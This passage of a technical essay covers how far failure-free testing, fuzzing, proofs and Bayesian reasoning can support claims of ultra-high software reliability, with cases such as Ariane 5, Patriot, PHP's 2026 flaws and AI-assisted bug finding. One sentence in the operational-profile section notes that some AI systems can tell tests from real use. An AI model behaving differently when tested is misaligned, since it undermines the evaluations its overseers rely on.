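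Butler and Finelli used Nagel and Skrivan's data to test whether repairs that each divide the failure rate by a fixed factor would quickly make a program ultra-reliable. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 1 in 1,300 over the first six stages of repair. On the fitted line, the rate falls by a factor of about 4 with each repair. At that pace, 23 repairs would bring the program to the reliability a flight control system needs.

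But programmers can't repair a fault until it causes a failure. The 23rd fault would do so about once in 10^14 inputs, or once in 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the six programs in the data, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The fitted line is also probably too optimistic. It predicts a twelvefold drop in the rate at the next repair in the first program, but each of the last three repairs reduced the rate by a factor of only about 1.5.

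### Diminishing returns

Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem at much lower levels of reliability. They applied a growth model to failures of a command and control system during testing. These are some of their figures, with both times in the same units:

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Testing time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
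| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 71 |

Between the first row and the last, testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They say they have seen this consistently in other data. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

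A fault that causes λ failures per hour has probability e^(−λT) of going undetected in T hours of testing, so on average it adds λe^(−λT) to the failure rate after testing. This contribution is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals about 0.37/T. Testing will almost certainly have revealed faults with much higher failure rates, and faults with much lower rates add little. If a program starts with N faults and every repair is perfect, its expected failure rate after testing is therefore at most 0.37N/T. Even for a program with a single fault, using this bound to guarantee an expected rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 370 million hours of testing.

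Testing will miss most faults that cause failures as rarely as those Adams found at IBM. A team that ran 1,000 copies of a program for a year would have only an 18% chance of seeing a particular fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years. In most software, such a fault would hardly be worth looking for. But one failure in 5,000 years is one in 44 million hours, so a single fault like this could raise a flight control system's failure rate to more than twenty times its limit.

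Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence from Adams that some large systems eventually stop improving because each repair is as likely to make the program worse as better.

### The record of airliners

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built an ultra-reliable system, they wouldn't know it was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time. Better statistics can't make up for the shortage of evidence. In their 2022 letter they still hold that nobody can demonstrate such reliability in advance.

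Some airliners do seem to have come close to it. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, infers from Boeing's accident statistics that critical computer systems like those of the Airbus A320 have failed about once every 100 million hours. Showing this took hundreds of millions of hours in service, which is consistent with the zero-failure rule. Under that rule, 95% confidence in such a rate requires 300 million hours without a failure.

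Daniels and Tudor are more optimistic. They conclude from the aviation record that meeting DO-178, the standard for airliner software, has been sufficient. The standard sets objectives for how developers work and check their results but does not require a measured failure rate. Daniels and Tudor write that in nearly 30 years, investigators have not attributed the loss of any passenger aircraft to software that was developed under DO-178B, the 1992 version, but failed to implement its requirements.

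Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is also a statistical argument, but a vague one. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of these systems had achieved one failure in a billion hours, and that following the standard was the reason. They could then estimate the chance that the next aircraft would meet the requirement. If 20 aircraft types out of 20 had met it, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule would give a 1 in 22 chance that the next one falls short. Littlewood and Strigini applied the rule to development methods in 1993 and thought that even estimates like this were probably optimistic, because a new product may not be similar enough to the old ones.

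## What decides whether test results carry over to use

Code doesn't wear out, so a program that passed 30,000 tests will pass them again in a century if it still runs on the same kind of machine. But people want to know what it will do with inputs it has not yet received. Calculations based on failure-free tests apply to those inputs only if certain assumptions hold about how the testers chose the test inputs, judged the results and set up the program. When an assumption fails, the calculated answer can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

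### Inputs drawn from the operational profile

In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch. Part of its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well for years. The software stored a number that depended on horizontal velocity in 16 bits, and Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed so much faster that the number no longer fitted. Both of the units that tracked the rocket's position shut down. The same fault had practically no chance of causing a failure on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5's path made failure practically certain.

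Running more tests can make up for smaller mismatches. Suppose no input is more than k times as likely in real use as in the tests. Then the real pfd is at most k times the pfd under the test profile, so testers need k times as many tests. With k = 10, the shutdown program would need 300,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. But no number of tests makes up for inputs that the testers leave out. If one real emergency in 100 is of a kind that the simulator can't produce, the program might fail in every such emergency. The tests alone then can't show that the pfd is below 1 in 100, which is 100 times the required limit.

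Nobody knows exactly which inputs a program will receive in use, or how often (its operational profile). Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, note that even a crude approximation takes developers considerable effort. A program that can tell a test from real use, as some AI systems can, breaks the assumption that tests represent use, however realistic the tests are in other ways.

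### An oracle that notices failures

An older version of a Rust library that searches text for patterns had a bug that never caused a crash. Given the text "zabb" and a pattern meaning "any character followed by abb, or else just b", it returned only "b" instead of the whole text. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) discusses a fuzzer that missed this bug because it had no oracle to check whether the answer was correct.

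*On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) defines an oracle's coverage as the chance that it rejects a wrong result. If the coverage is c, testers see failures at a rate of only cp, so for 95% confidence they need about 3/(cp) clean tests instead of 3/p. An oracle that detects half of all failures doubles the number for the shutdown program to 60,000. If the oracle detects only crashes, and one failure in 100 is a crash, the number is 3 million.

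A person can check a few hundred results by eye, but testers who need many thousands have to automate the checking. Bertolino and Strigini point out that an automated checker, or oracle, can usually check only conditions that every right answer meets, and some wrong answers meet them too. In property-based testing, for instance, testers state a general fact about the program, and a tool tries random inputs to find one that violates it. One such fact is that adding two numbers should give the same result in either order (Keles 2026, *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*), but a function that multiplied them by mistake would also pass this test.

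Nobody has written down such properties for most programs. In 2025 Anthropic researchers presented an AI agent that infers them from a program's documentation, comments and function names, and writes tests for them. This gives testers more checks, but a misleading comment can produce a wrong check.

A stronger method is to compare the program with a second one that does the same job. matklad recommends writing a slow, simple version of an algorithm and checking that the fast version always agrees with it. A new fuzzer that matklad wrote for the old Rust library found a different bug first and then the one with "zabb". matklad admits that this is weak evidence, because it is easier to write a fuzzer that finds a bug you already know about. Two versions can also share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's 27 versions did, though this is less likely when one version is very simple.

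### Independent tests and realistic starting states

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the clock lost about a ten-millionth of a second at every tick. This error didn't matter soon after a restart, but the battery had been running for about 100 hours. Its clock was off by a third of a second, so its radar searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. Short tests that each began with a restart would have missed the problem, however many were run.

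Frankl and colleagues suggest that for programs with memory, testers can treat a whole sequence of inputs, starting from a standard reset state, as one test. The arithmetic is then valid, but only for sequences as long as those in real use. Bertolino and Strigini mention the alternative of treating the program's stored state as part of its input and drawing it at random too, as with the 16-bit counter. They add that if a programmer forgets to set a variable's initial value, the result may depend on what is already in the machine's memory. This dependence multiplies the number of possible inputs and allows faults that cause failures far more rarely.

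Tests that resemble one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. Suppose 30,000 simulated emergencies are really 30 scenarios, each repeated 1,000 times with slightly different sensor noise. If only the scenario determines whether the program succeeds, the testers have effectively run 30 independent tests. If the program passes them all, the results support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below about 1 in 10, a thousand times weaker than the claim the testers wanted to make.

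### The same program in testing and in use

Developers often add checks to a program for testing and turn them off before release to make the program faster. Bertolino and Strigini warn that the released program then differs from the one that passed the tests. The checking code can hide a fault, for instance if a stray memory write lands harmlessly in it. Debugging tools that insert code or interrupt the program cause the same problem. Developers can leave the checks in, or run the versions with and without them side by side and investigate any difference.

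Repairs and updates also change the program, and swapping one "greater than" for a "less than" could turn a nearly perfect shutdown program into one that fails on almost every demand. Suppose a team's record suggests that one update in 100 introduces a fault with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 100. A single update then adds 1 in 10,000 to the expected pfd, which is the program's whole allowance.

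### No help from neighbouring inputs

If a bridge carries a steady load of 40 tonnes in a test, engineers can infer from physics that it will carry any lighter steady load. But a small change in a program's input can change its output abruptly. For example, a sum that is only 1 too high for its variable wraps round to zero. A test of a program is therefore direct evidence about only the input tested.

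Random testing doesn't require smoothness, because the zero-failure rule depends only on how the testers draw the inputs. But without smoothness, testers who learn that they used the wrong profile can't work out what the program does on inputs they never tried. A bridge engineer who learns that lorries will be 10% heavier than expected, by contrast, can often calculate the effect from the existing tests. Software testers also have no equivalent of building a bridge to carry twice its expected load.

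### Testability

Passing a test is better evidence that a program has no faults if a faulty program would probably have failed it. Bertolino and Strigini define a program's testability as the chance that one test exposes it as faulty, given that it is faulty. This chance depends on the inputs and the oracle as well as on the program.

They give an example in which 200 out of 10,000 programs are correct, and a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing all its tests. All 200 correct programs pass, and so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passes therefore has only a 29% chance of being correct, even though the tests give 95% confidence in the statistical sense. In general, if the testability is t and the chance that the program was correct beforehand is P, the chance that it is correct after T clean tests is

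P / (P + (1 − t)^T (1 − P)).

This increases with t, and Jeffrey Voas and other researchers had concluded that developers should design programs that are more likely to fail if they contain a fault. Bertolino and Strigini disagree. If the tests follow the operational profile and a perfect oracle looks only at outputs, t is also the pfd of the program if it is faulty. These are the results of their formulas for a program with a 10% chance of being correct beforehand and 1,000 clean tests:

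| Testability | Chance the program is correct | Expected pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 11% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 in 500 | 45% | 1 in 910 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.96% | 1 in 260,000 |

Raising the testability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 quadruples the chance that the program is correct, but also makes it twelve times as likely to fail on the next demand. The tests catch more of the faulty programs, but the ones they miss fail much more often. Above about 1 in 500 here, the tests catch so many faulty programs that raising the testability makes failure less likely.

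Developers can avoid this trade-off by making faults easier to see without making failures more likely. Suppose that in one test of the shutdown program, both temperatures and the pressure are very high. The sum of the temperatures wraps round to a low number, but the high pressure triggers the rods anyway. An oracle that checks only the rods passes the result. If the program also checks that the sum is no smaller than either temperature, the testers find the fault. Bertolino and Strigini also recommend running several versions of a program and voting on the result, because disagreements reveal faults during testing, while in use the vote overrides the faulty version's output.

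The main difficulty is that nobody can measure testability directly, because it concerns faults that nobody has found. Researchers have estimated it by planting simple faults in a program and counting how many the tests reveal. But real faults in large, mature programs are often subtle mismatches between components, which are hard to imitate. Debugging also lowers testability, because testers tend to remove the most visible faults first. Bertolino and Strigini conclude that this kind of reasoning can't demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

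### Which testing methods deliver the most reliability

Most testers choose inputs to find faults, which Frankl and colleagues call debug testing, rather than drawing them from the operational profile. In partition testing, they divide the inputs into groups that they expect the program to treat alike and try a few from each. In coverage-based testing, the groups come from the program's source code, and testers might continue until they have executed every statement at least once. Both methods depend on a limited kind of smoothness, because one input has to represent its whole group.

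Earlier researchers had compared methods by how likely they were to find at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues compared them by the reliability of the program once developers have repaired everything the tests revealed. They gave each fault a failure rate q, its chance of causing a failure on one input in real use, and a detection rate d, its chance of causing one in a debug test. If repairs are perfect and the oracle misses nothing, the expected pfd after T debug tests is

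Σ q(1 − d)^T,

where the sum runs over all the faults. In operational testing, which draws inputs from the operational profile, each fault's detection rate is the same as its failure rate, so the expected pfd is Σ q(1 − q)^T.

If a program has only one fault, debug testing is better than operational testing whenever d, the chance that a debug test triggers the fault, is greater than q, the chance that an input from actual use does. With several faults, debug testing can find more failures than operational testing and still leave the program less reliable. In what Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", testers repair many faults that would rarely have caused a failure in use but miss one that would cause failures much more often.

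The best method can also change as testing goes on. In one of their examples, a program has one large fault, which debug testing is good at finding, and 19 small ones, which it nearly always misses. After 400 tests, the expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. The two are level after about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, the expected pfd is down to 0.0007 with operational testing but still 0.0019 with debug testing.

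Another example shows how good a debug tester's intuition has to be. A program has one fault with a failure rate of 0.01 and five with a rate of 0.001 each, and the target is a pfd of 0.01 or less. The testers can run only six tests. In debug testing they divide the inputs into six groups with one fault in each, and try one input from each. The test in the large fault's group has a 1% chance of finding it.

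| Method | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|
| Operational testing | 5.8% |
| Debug testing, certain to find each small fault | 100% |
| Debug testing, 70% chance of finding each small fault | 17.6% |
| Debug testing, 50% chance of finding each small fault | 4.1% |

In the last row, the right test is 500 times as likely as an operational test to find each small fault. The testers are almost certain to find at least one fault, and the expected pfd is slightly better than with operational testing. But they are less likely to meet the target, because that requires finding either the large fault or all five small ones.

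These examples are contrived, as Frankl and colleagues admit, and the model assumes that every tester repairs a given failure in the same way. Still, the model supports the lesson from Musa's telephone system that finding more faults need not make a program much more reliable. It also supports using debug testing first, to remove faults efficiently, and operational testing afterwards, to measure how reliable the program has become. Only operational testing gives a figure for the pfd; debug testing does not, even if it executes every statement and finds nothing.

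Keles, who develops testing tools, filed more than 500 bug reports in a month. In November 2026, Keles wondered whether the bugs were that important if billions of people had never run into them.

### Can statistics describe software errors?

All of this assumes that statistics can describe software failures. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, deny that this is true in general. They argue that statistics requires random variables, which "admit of no conditionality", whereas programs are full of instructions of the form "if this, then that". The only other general method, they say, is to test every path, which they consider infeasible for programs longer than about 300 lines. They conclude that, unlike science done without software, science that relies on larger programs has errors whose distribution nobody can know.

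The philosopher Nicola Angius replied that other sciences are in a similar position, since nobody can check every instance of a physical law either. *The problem of justification of empirical hypotheses in software testing* (Angius 2014) treats a specification as a hypothesis about the program, and a test as an experiment that might refute it. On this view, reliability estimates use Bayesian reasoning to confirm such hypotheses. Giuseppe Primiero, another philosopher of computing, also published a comment. Symons and Horner answered both, arguing that there is a real difference because scientists working without software can describe at least part of the error with random variables.

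A later paper, Symons and Horner's *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, gives a more careful version. The errors in one part of a program might have a probability distribution while those in another part do not. If a finite sample happened to come entirely from the first part, the testers would unknowingly apply statistics where it isn't valid. Symons and Horner add that such a sample would not really be random.

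But, as with the zero-failure rule, the randomness comes from the random draw of inputs. A random variable is a number that depends on the outcome of a chance event. (Mathematicians add a technical condition, which every function on a finite set meets.) Here the chance event is the draw of an input from the operational profile, and the number is 1 if the program fails on that input and 0 if it doesn't. There are finitely many inputs, because real inputs are strings of bits of limited length. If a run that exceeds a time limit counts as a failure, every input has a definite value, however complex the code. If-then conditions cause no difficulty, because a random variable can itself be an if-then rule, such as "1 if the die shows a six, otherwise 0".

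The two-part program isn't a problem either. Whether a sample is random depends only on how the testers draw it, so a random sample can still miss the second part of the program. If that part handles 1% of real inputs, 300 random tests have about a 5% chance of missing it, which a 95% confidence level already allows for.

Symons and Horner have a point about some uses of software in science. A climate scientist may run a simulation once, on one set of data, and want to know whether that result is right. The scientist hasn't drawn the data at random from any profile, so a pfd may not help much. A pfd also doesn't show which inputs cause failures. It holds only for the profile the testers sampled, so it is useless if somebody can choose the inputs.

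### When an attacker chooses the inputs

An attacker who knows an input that makes a program fail can send it every time. The chance of failure is then 1, even if the input would turn up by accident only once in a trillion requests. Security therefore depends on whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find.

Testing can still provide some evidence if the testers search for failures the way an attacker would. Suppose a company tests a program on n inputs from a fuzzer and finds no failures, and an attacker then runs the same fuzzer. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the program has about an even chance of handling another n inputs without failing. If the attacker has ten times as much computing power and tries 10n inputs, the chance falls to about 9%.

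Simple fuzzers generate inputs blindly. Guided fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and make small changes to it, so they gradually work their way deeper. To estimate how much a fuzzer has yet to discover, researchers have borrowed a method that I. J. Good developed from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't seen. The Good-Turing estimate is

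f₁ / n,

where n is the number of animals caught and f₁ is the number of species caught exactly once. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to come.

Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist who studies fuzzing, applied this to software by treating each path through a program, or each part of its code, as a species. If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and 50 paths have come up exactly once, the chance that the next input follows a new path is about 1 in 20,000. If the fuzzer has found no failures, and the first failure would involve a new path, this figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a failure. The limit is cautious because most new paths are harmless.

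The estimate works for a fuzzer that always draws inputs the same way. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme and two colleagues found that the estimate badly understates the risk for guided fuzzers. A guided fuzzer gets better at reaching a fault as it gathers information about the program, so its early inputs are not a fair sample of its later ones. An engineer who trusted the estimate might stop testing far too soon.

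As a fuzzer runs for longer, each new bug takes more computation to find. Böhme and Brandon Falk found in 2020 that twice as many machines find the same bugs in about half the time, but finding linearly more bugs in a fixed time takes exponentially more machines.

All these estimates cover only the inputs the fuzzer tends to generate and the failures it detects. An attacker with a different method can do much better. Anthropic says its Claude Opus 4.6 model reads code as a human researcher would, for instance by studying past repairs to look for similar, unrepaired bugs. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude found more than 500 previously unknown security flaws in well-tested open-source software. In two weeks it found 22 in the Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high-severity, nearly a fifth as many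 high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Claude's attempts at proof also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026).

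The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one bug appeared when a request reached PHP's memory limit "at exactly the wrong moment". PHP could then leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted its memory. Ordinary requests would rarely trigger the bug, and when one did, the website's owner might have seen only an unexplained crash.

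Suppose PHP had handled a trillion ordinary requests without a failure of this kind. By the zero-failure rule, we could then be 95% confident that the chance of such a failure was below 3 in a trillion per ordinary request. That could be true and still give no protection against an attacker who can design a request to run out of memory at the right moment. Ten years of heavy use showed that ordinary visitors would very rarely trigger the flaw, but it gave almost no evidence about whether an attacker could.

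The absence of known attacks was also weak evidence. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces this flaw to a security audit in 2024. PHP's developers disagreed about how to repair it, because some possible changes would have broken existing software. They were few and busy, nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code, and the work stalled repeatedly. An outside review by AI companies raised the alarm in August 2026. Whittaker reports that researchers at Calif, a security company, had developed working attacks with some help from AI. In effect, the developers had relied on past failures to find an attack, which became weaker evidence once searchers had better tools.

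Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates attackers' first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October, four days before the repairs, and reports "mass activity" soon after the repairs. At the end of the month, Whittaker judged that website owners had largely escaped a wave of mass hacks, so most of the attempts may have failed. In November, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, the maintainers repaired seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October repair.

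### Finding wrong answers without an oracle

Fuzzers usually can't detect a logic bug, where the program breaks a rule about what it should do but keeps running. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested whether language models could find such bugs by working out the rules from the code.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes the experiment. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, nine of them from the database SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code as it was before the repair. The model had three attempts at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt. It got credit for a bug if any input made the original and repaired versions give different results. The researchers compared four methods, first with the code alone and then with a statement of the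 rule that the bug broke:

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of actual inputs and uses a solver to find inputs that reach a particular point in the program. In an informal proof, the model tries to construct an argument that the code is correct and looks for the step that fails.

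With 21 bugs, the gap between 11 and 8 could easily be luck. Supplying the rule had a much clearer effect. It nearly doubled the score for code review and took informal proof from 8 bugs to all 21, so for these two methods the hardest part was working out what the program should do. Fuzzing found only one bug even with the rule, probably because few of the inputs it tried would have triggered the others.

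The scoring required a repaired version for comparison, which nobody has for an undiscovered bug. But in separate work the researchers found new bugs, including some in macOS, the Rust compiler and the part of Linux that checks small programs before letting them run inside the kernel.

The benchmark also gives a rough idea of how much a clean review lowers the odds that a bug is present. If a review by Mythos 5 has an 11 in 21 chance of finding a bug of this kind, a review that finds nothing multiplies those odds by 10/21, roughly halving them. The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 from the code alone, so a clean review by that model would cut the odds to less than a third of their previous value. Both figures assume that undiscovered bugs are no harder to find than those in the benchmark, all of which somebody had already found.

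## Combining tests with proofs and other prior evidence

Before testing the shutdown program, an assessor already knows something about it, such as how simple it is, how the developers' earlier products have performed, and whether anyone has proved parts of it correct. The assessor can express this knowledge as a prior, the probability of a claim about the program before testing, and use Bayes' theorem to update it with the test results. The updated probability is called the posterior.

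### An even chance of having no faults

Suppose the assessor gives the shutdown program an even chance of having no faults, and it then handles 50,000 demands without a failure. A program with no faults was certain to do this. Suppose also that any fault would cause a pfd of at least 1 in 10,000. A faulty program then had at most a 0.67% chance of getting this far, because (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 is 0.0067. The probability that the program has no faults is now at least

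0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0067) = 99.3%.

But if a fault might cause a pfd of only 1 in a million, a faulty program had a 95% chance of passing the tests, and the same calculation gives 51%. Passing therefore gives the assessor almost no evidence about whether the program has a fault.

So the result depends heavily on the smallest pfd that a fault could cause. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, warn that setting this minimum is a very strong claim, because no amount of testing can correct it. They spread their prior over many possible pfds, so that a pfd between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 is as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on down. If the prior gives an even chance of no faults and the smallest possible pfd is 1 in a million, 50,000 demands without a failure raise the chance of no faults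 to about 85%. If the smallest is 1 in 100 trillion, the same tests raise it to 61%.

A minimum pfd of 1 in 10,000 would be hard to defend for the shutdown program, because the undersized variable gave it a pfd of 0.002 at one plant but only 1 in a million at another. But a program whose only fault has a pfd of 1 in a million easily meets the regulator's requirement, so the assessor may care more about how often the program will fail than about whether it is perfect.

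### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every range of pfds, and experts find it hard to give even one or two. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs and assumes the worst case consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with a single belief, an expert's confidence of 1 − x that the pfd is no higher than y, which leaves a doubt of x.

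The chance of failure on the next demand is the expert's average pfd. The worst case puts all the confidence at y itself and all the doubt at a pfd of 1, meaning a program that always fails. The average is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

This bound is higher than the doubt, however small y is. So someone who is 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 can guarantee only that the chance of failure is below about 1 in 99.

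The regulators of Sizewell B faced this problem in the early 1990s. The plant's protection software originally had to meet a pfd of 1 in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough, and a review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was sufficient. According to Bishop and colleagues, some of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. Their formula requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim to justify this.

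Tests improve the bound quickly. With 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.0005, the bound is 0.0105 before any tests and 0.000573 after 50 clean demands. A program that always fails would have failed the first test, so in the worst case the remaining 1% probability moves from a pfd of 1 to a pfd near 1/n, where n is the number of clean demands. A program with a much higher pfd would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower pfd would add little risk.

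However many tests the program passes, this bound can't fall below y, because the expert hasn't specified how the confidence is spread below y. To get a lower bound, the expert can add a belief that the program may have no faults. Bishop and colleagues conclude that enough demands without a failure would then make the expert almost certain that there are none. But they place the rest of the confidence at y, which isn't the worst case for long runs. The expert's stated beliefs also allow a pfd of 1 in a million or a billion, and the tests would barely count against a pfd that small.

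The chance of failure on the next demand keeps falling, but more slowly than they suggest. If the software had an even chance of being fault-free before testing, and we assume nothing about the size of any fault, the chance is at most about 0.28/n after n clean demands. After 50,000 clean demands, that limit is about 1 in 180,000, compared with a chance of 1 in 50,002 if every pfd was equally likely beforehand.

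### When failure-free running lowers confidence

These calculations assume that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability λ that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. If λ equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, the program either passes every test or fails every test. A program with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many are run.

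They consider assessors who put a 5% probability on this kind of clustering. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest confidence they can justify in a pfd below 1 in 10,000 rises at first, then falls towards zero. If tests are independent, any pfd above zero makes a failure likely eventually, so a long enough clean run is evidence against even a very small pfd. But it isn't evidence against perfect clustering, under which clean runs of any length are equally likely. In practice, a long clean run might be due to a test generator that produces only easy demands, or an oracle that misses failures.

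A program with no faults also predicts clean runs of any length. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that if the program may have no faults, confidence keeps rising, but only up to a limit. If P is the prior probability of no faults and φ is the prior probability of clustering, the limit is very close to

P / (P + φ).

With a 50% chance of no faults and a 5% chance of clustering, the assessor can never be more than 91% confident. Confidence can reach 99% only if the chance of clustering is below about 0.5%.

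Small doubts can have large effects when the assessor rules out the possibility that the program is perfect. In one of their examples, a program passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is below about 1 in 21,000. With a 0.35% chance of clustering, that bound rises to 1 in 10. These are worst cases, and an assessor with evidence that the tests were sound can rule them out.

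A few test failures can help build confidence. One failure among many successes shows that the program neither passes every test nor fails every test, so confidence can eventually approach certainty, though only after many more tests. Giving the oracle outputs that are known to be wrong and checking that it rejects them provides some of the same reassurance with less effort.

### Bootstrapping trust from safe operation

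Operators can also gather evidence while a system is in use. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini proposed a way to do this for driverless cars, which they call bootstrapping confidence. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes it, operators deploy a system in stages. At each stage they use conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period. If the system runs safely, this chance rises and operators can allow more use.

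The calculation depends mainly on how the amount of future use compares with past experience. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds that more past demands for each future one, or a stronger prior, supports a stronger claim. For the shutdown program after 50,000 clean demands, the chances of surviving further demands without a failure are:

| Further demands | Every pfd equally likely beforehand | At least, with a 50% prior chance of no faults | At least, with a 95% prior chance of no faults |
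|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 83% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | 9% | 60% | 96% |
| Any number | Falls towards 0% | 50% | 95% |

The last two columns show values under the worst-case assumption about any fault. These values never fall below the prior probability that the program has no faults, because a program without faults never fails.

Bootstrapping limits the risk at each stage but not the total. With a 50% prior, operators who extend use by a tenth at each stage face less than a 3% risk of failure each time. It takes about 24 such stages to increase experience tenfold, and the risk of at least one failure during them could be as high as 40%. But bootstrapping may reveal a serious fault while only a few copies are in use.

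The argument also assumes that the program and its surroundings stay the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* cites later work that applies evidence about a program to a changed version of it, but this requires some reason to believe the change was an improvement.

### A proof as a probability of having no faults

A proof of full correctness supports the claim that the program never fails, rather than that it fails less than once in a given number of demands. The doubt is whether the proof's premises are true. Rushby (2007), in *What Use is Verified Software?*, therefore treats formal verification as uncertain evidence for an unconditional claim. For example, an assessor might be 99.9% confident that a program has no run-time errors.

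Suppose the assessor of a verified shutdown program sees a 4% chance that the specification omits something important and a 1% chance that another part of the trusted base is wrong. That leaves about a 95% chance of no faults. The program then has to handle about 16,500 demands without a failure to reach a 99% posterior probability that its probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 10,000. If the assessor had started with an even chance of no faults, the program would need about 46,000 failure-free demands, nearly the same as under the zero-failure rule.

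Here "no faults" has to mean that the whole system will never fail in a way that matters, whatever the written specification says. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols of three verified systems, but they found bugs elsewhere in each system. If we knew nothing else, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule would give the next verified protocol a 4 in 5 chance of having no bugs that such a study could find, but the next complete system only a 1 in 5 chance.

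A proof of a weak property, such as the absence of run-time errors, doesn't directly support a high probability that a program has no faults, but Rushby suggests such proofs are still a useful check on other methods. If an analyser finds a possible division by zero in a program that has passed all its tests, the tests weren't thorough enough.

### Why independently written versions fail together

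Taking a vote among the outputs of versions written by separate teams would also strengthen a claim, if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming*.

Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately but used the same carefully checked specification, and each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

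Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on some inputs eight versions failed together. Butler and Finelli give the average failure rate as 0.0007 per input. At that rate, if failures were independent, the chance of eight versions failing together even once in a million inputs would be less than one in a trillion.

Most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience, so the rate of joint failures may not apply to professional teams. But we can still expect some joint failures, because different programmers can find the same parts of a problem hard. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

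Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee turned this idea into a mathematical model. Let d be the chance that a version from a randomly chosen team fails on a given demand, a measure of how difficult the demand is. One version fails with probability equal to the average of d, and two fail together with probability equal to the average of d², which is

(average of d)² + variance of d.

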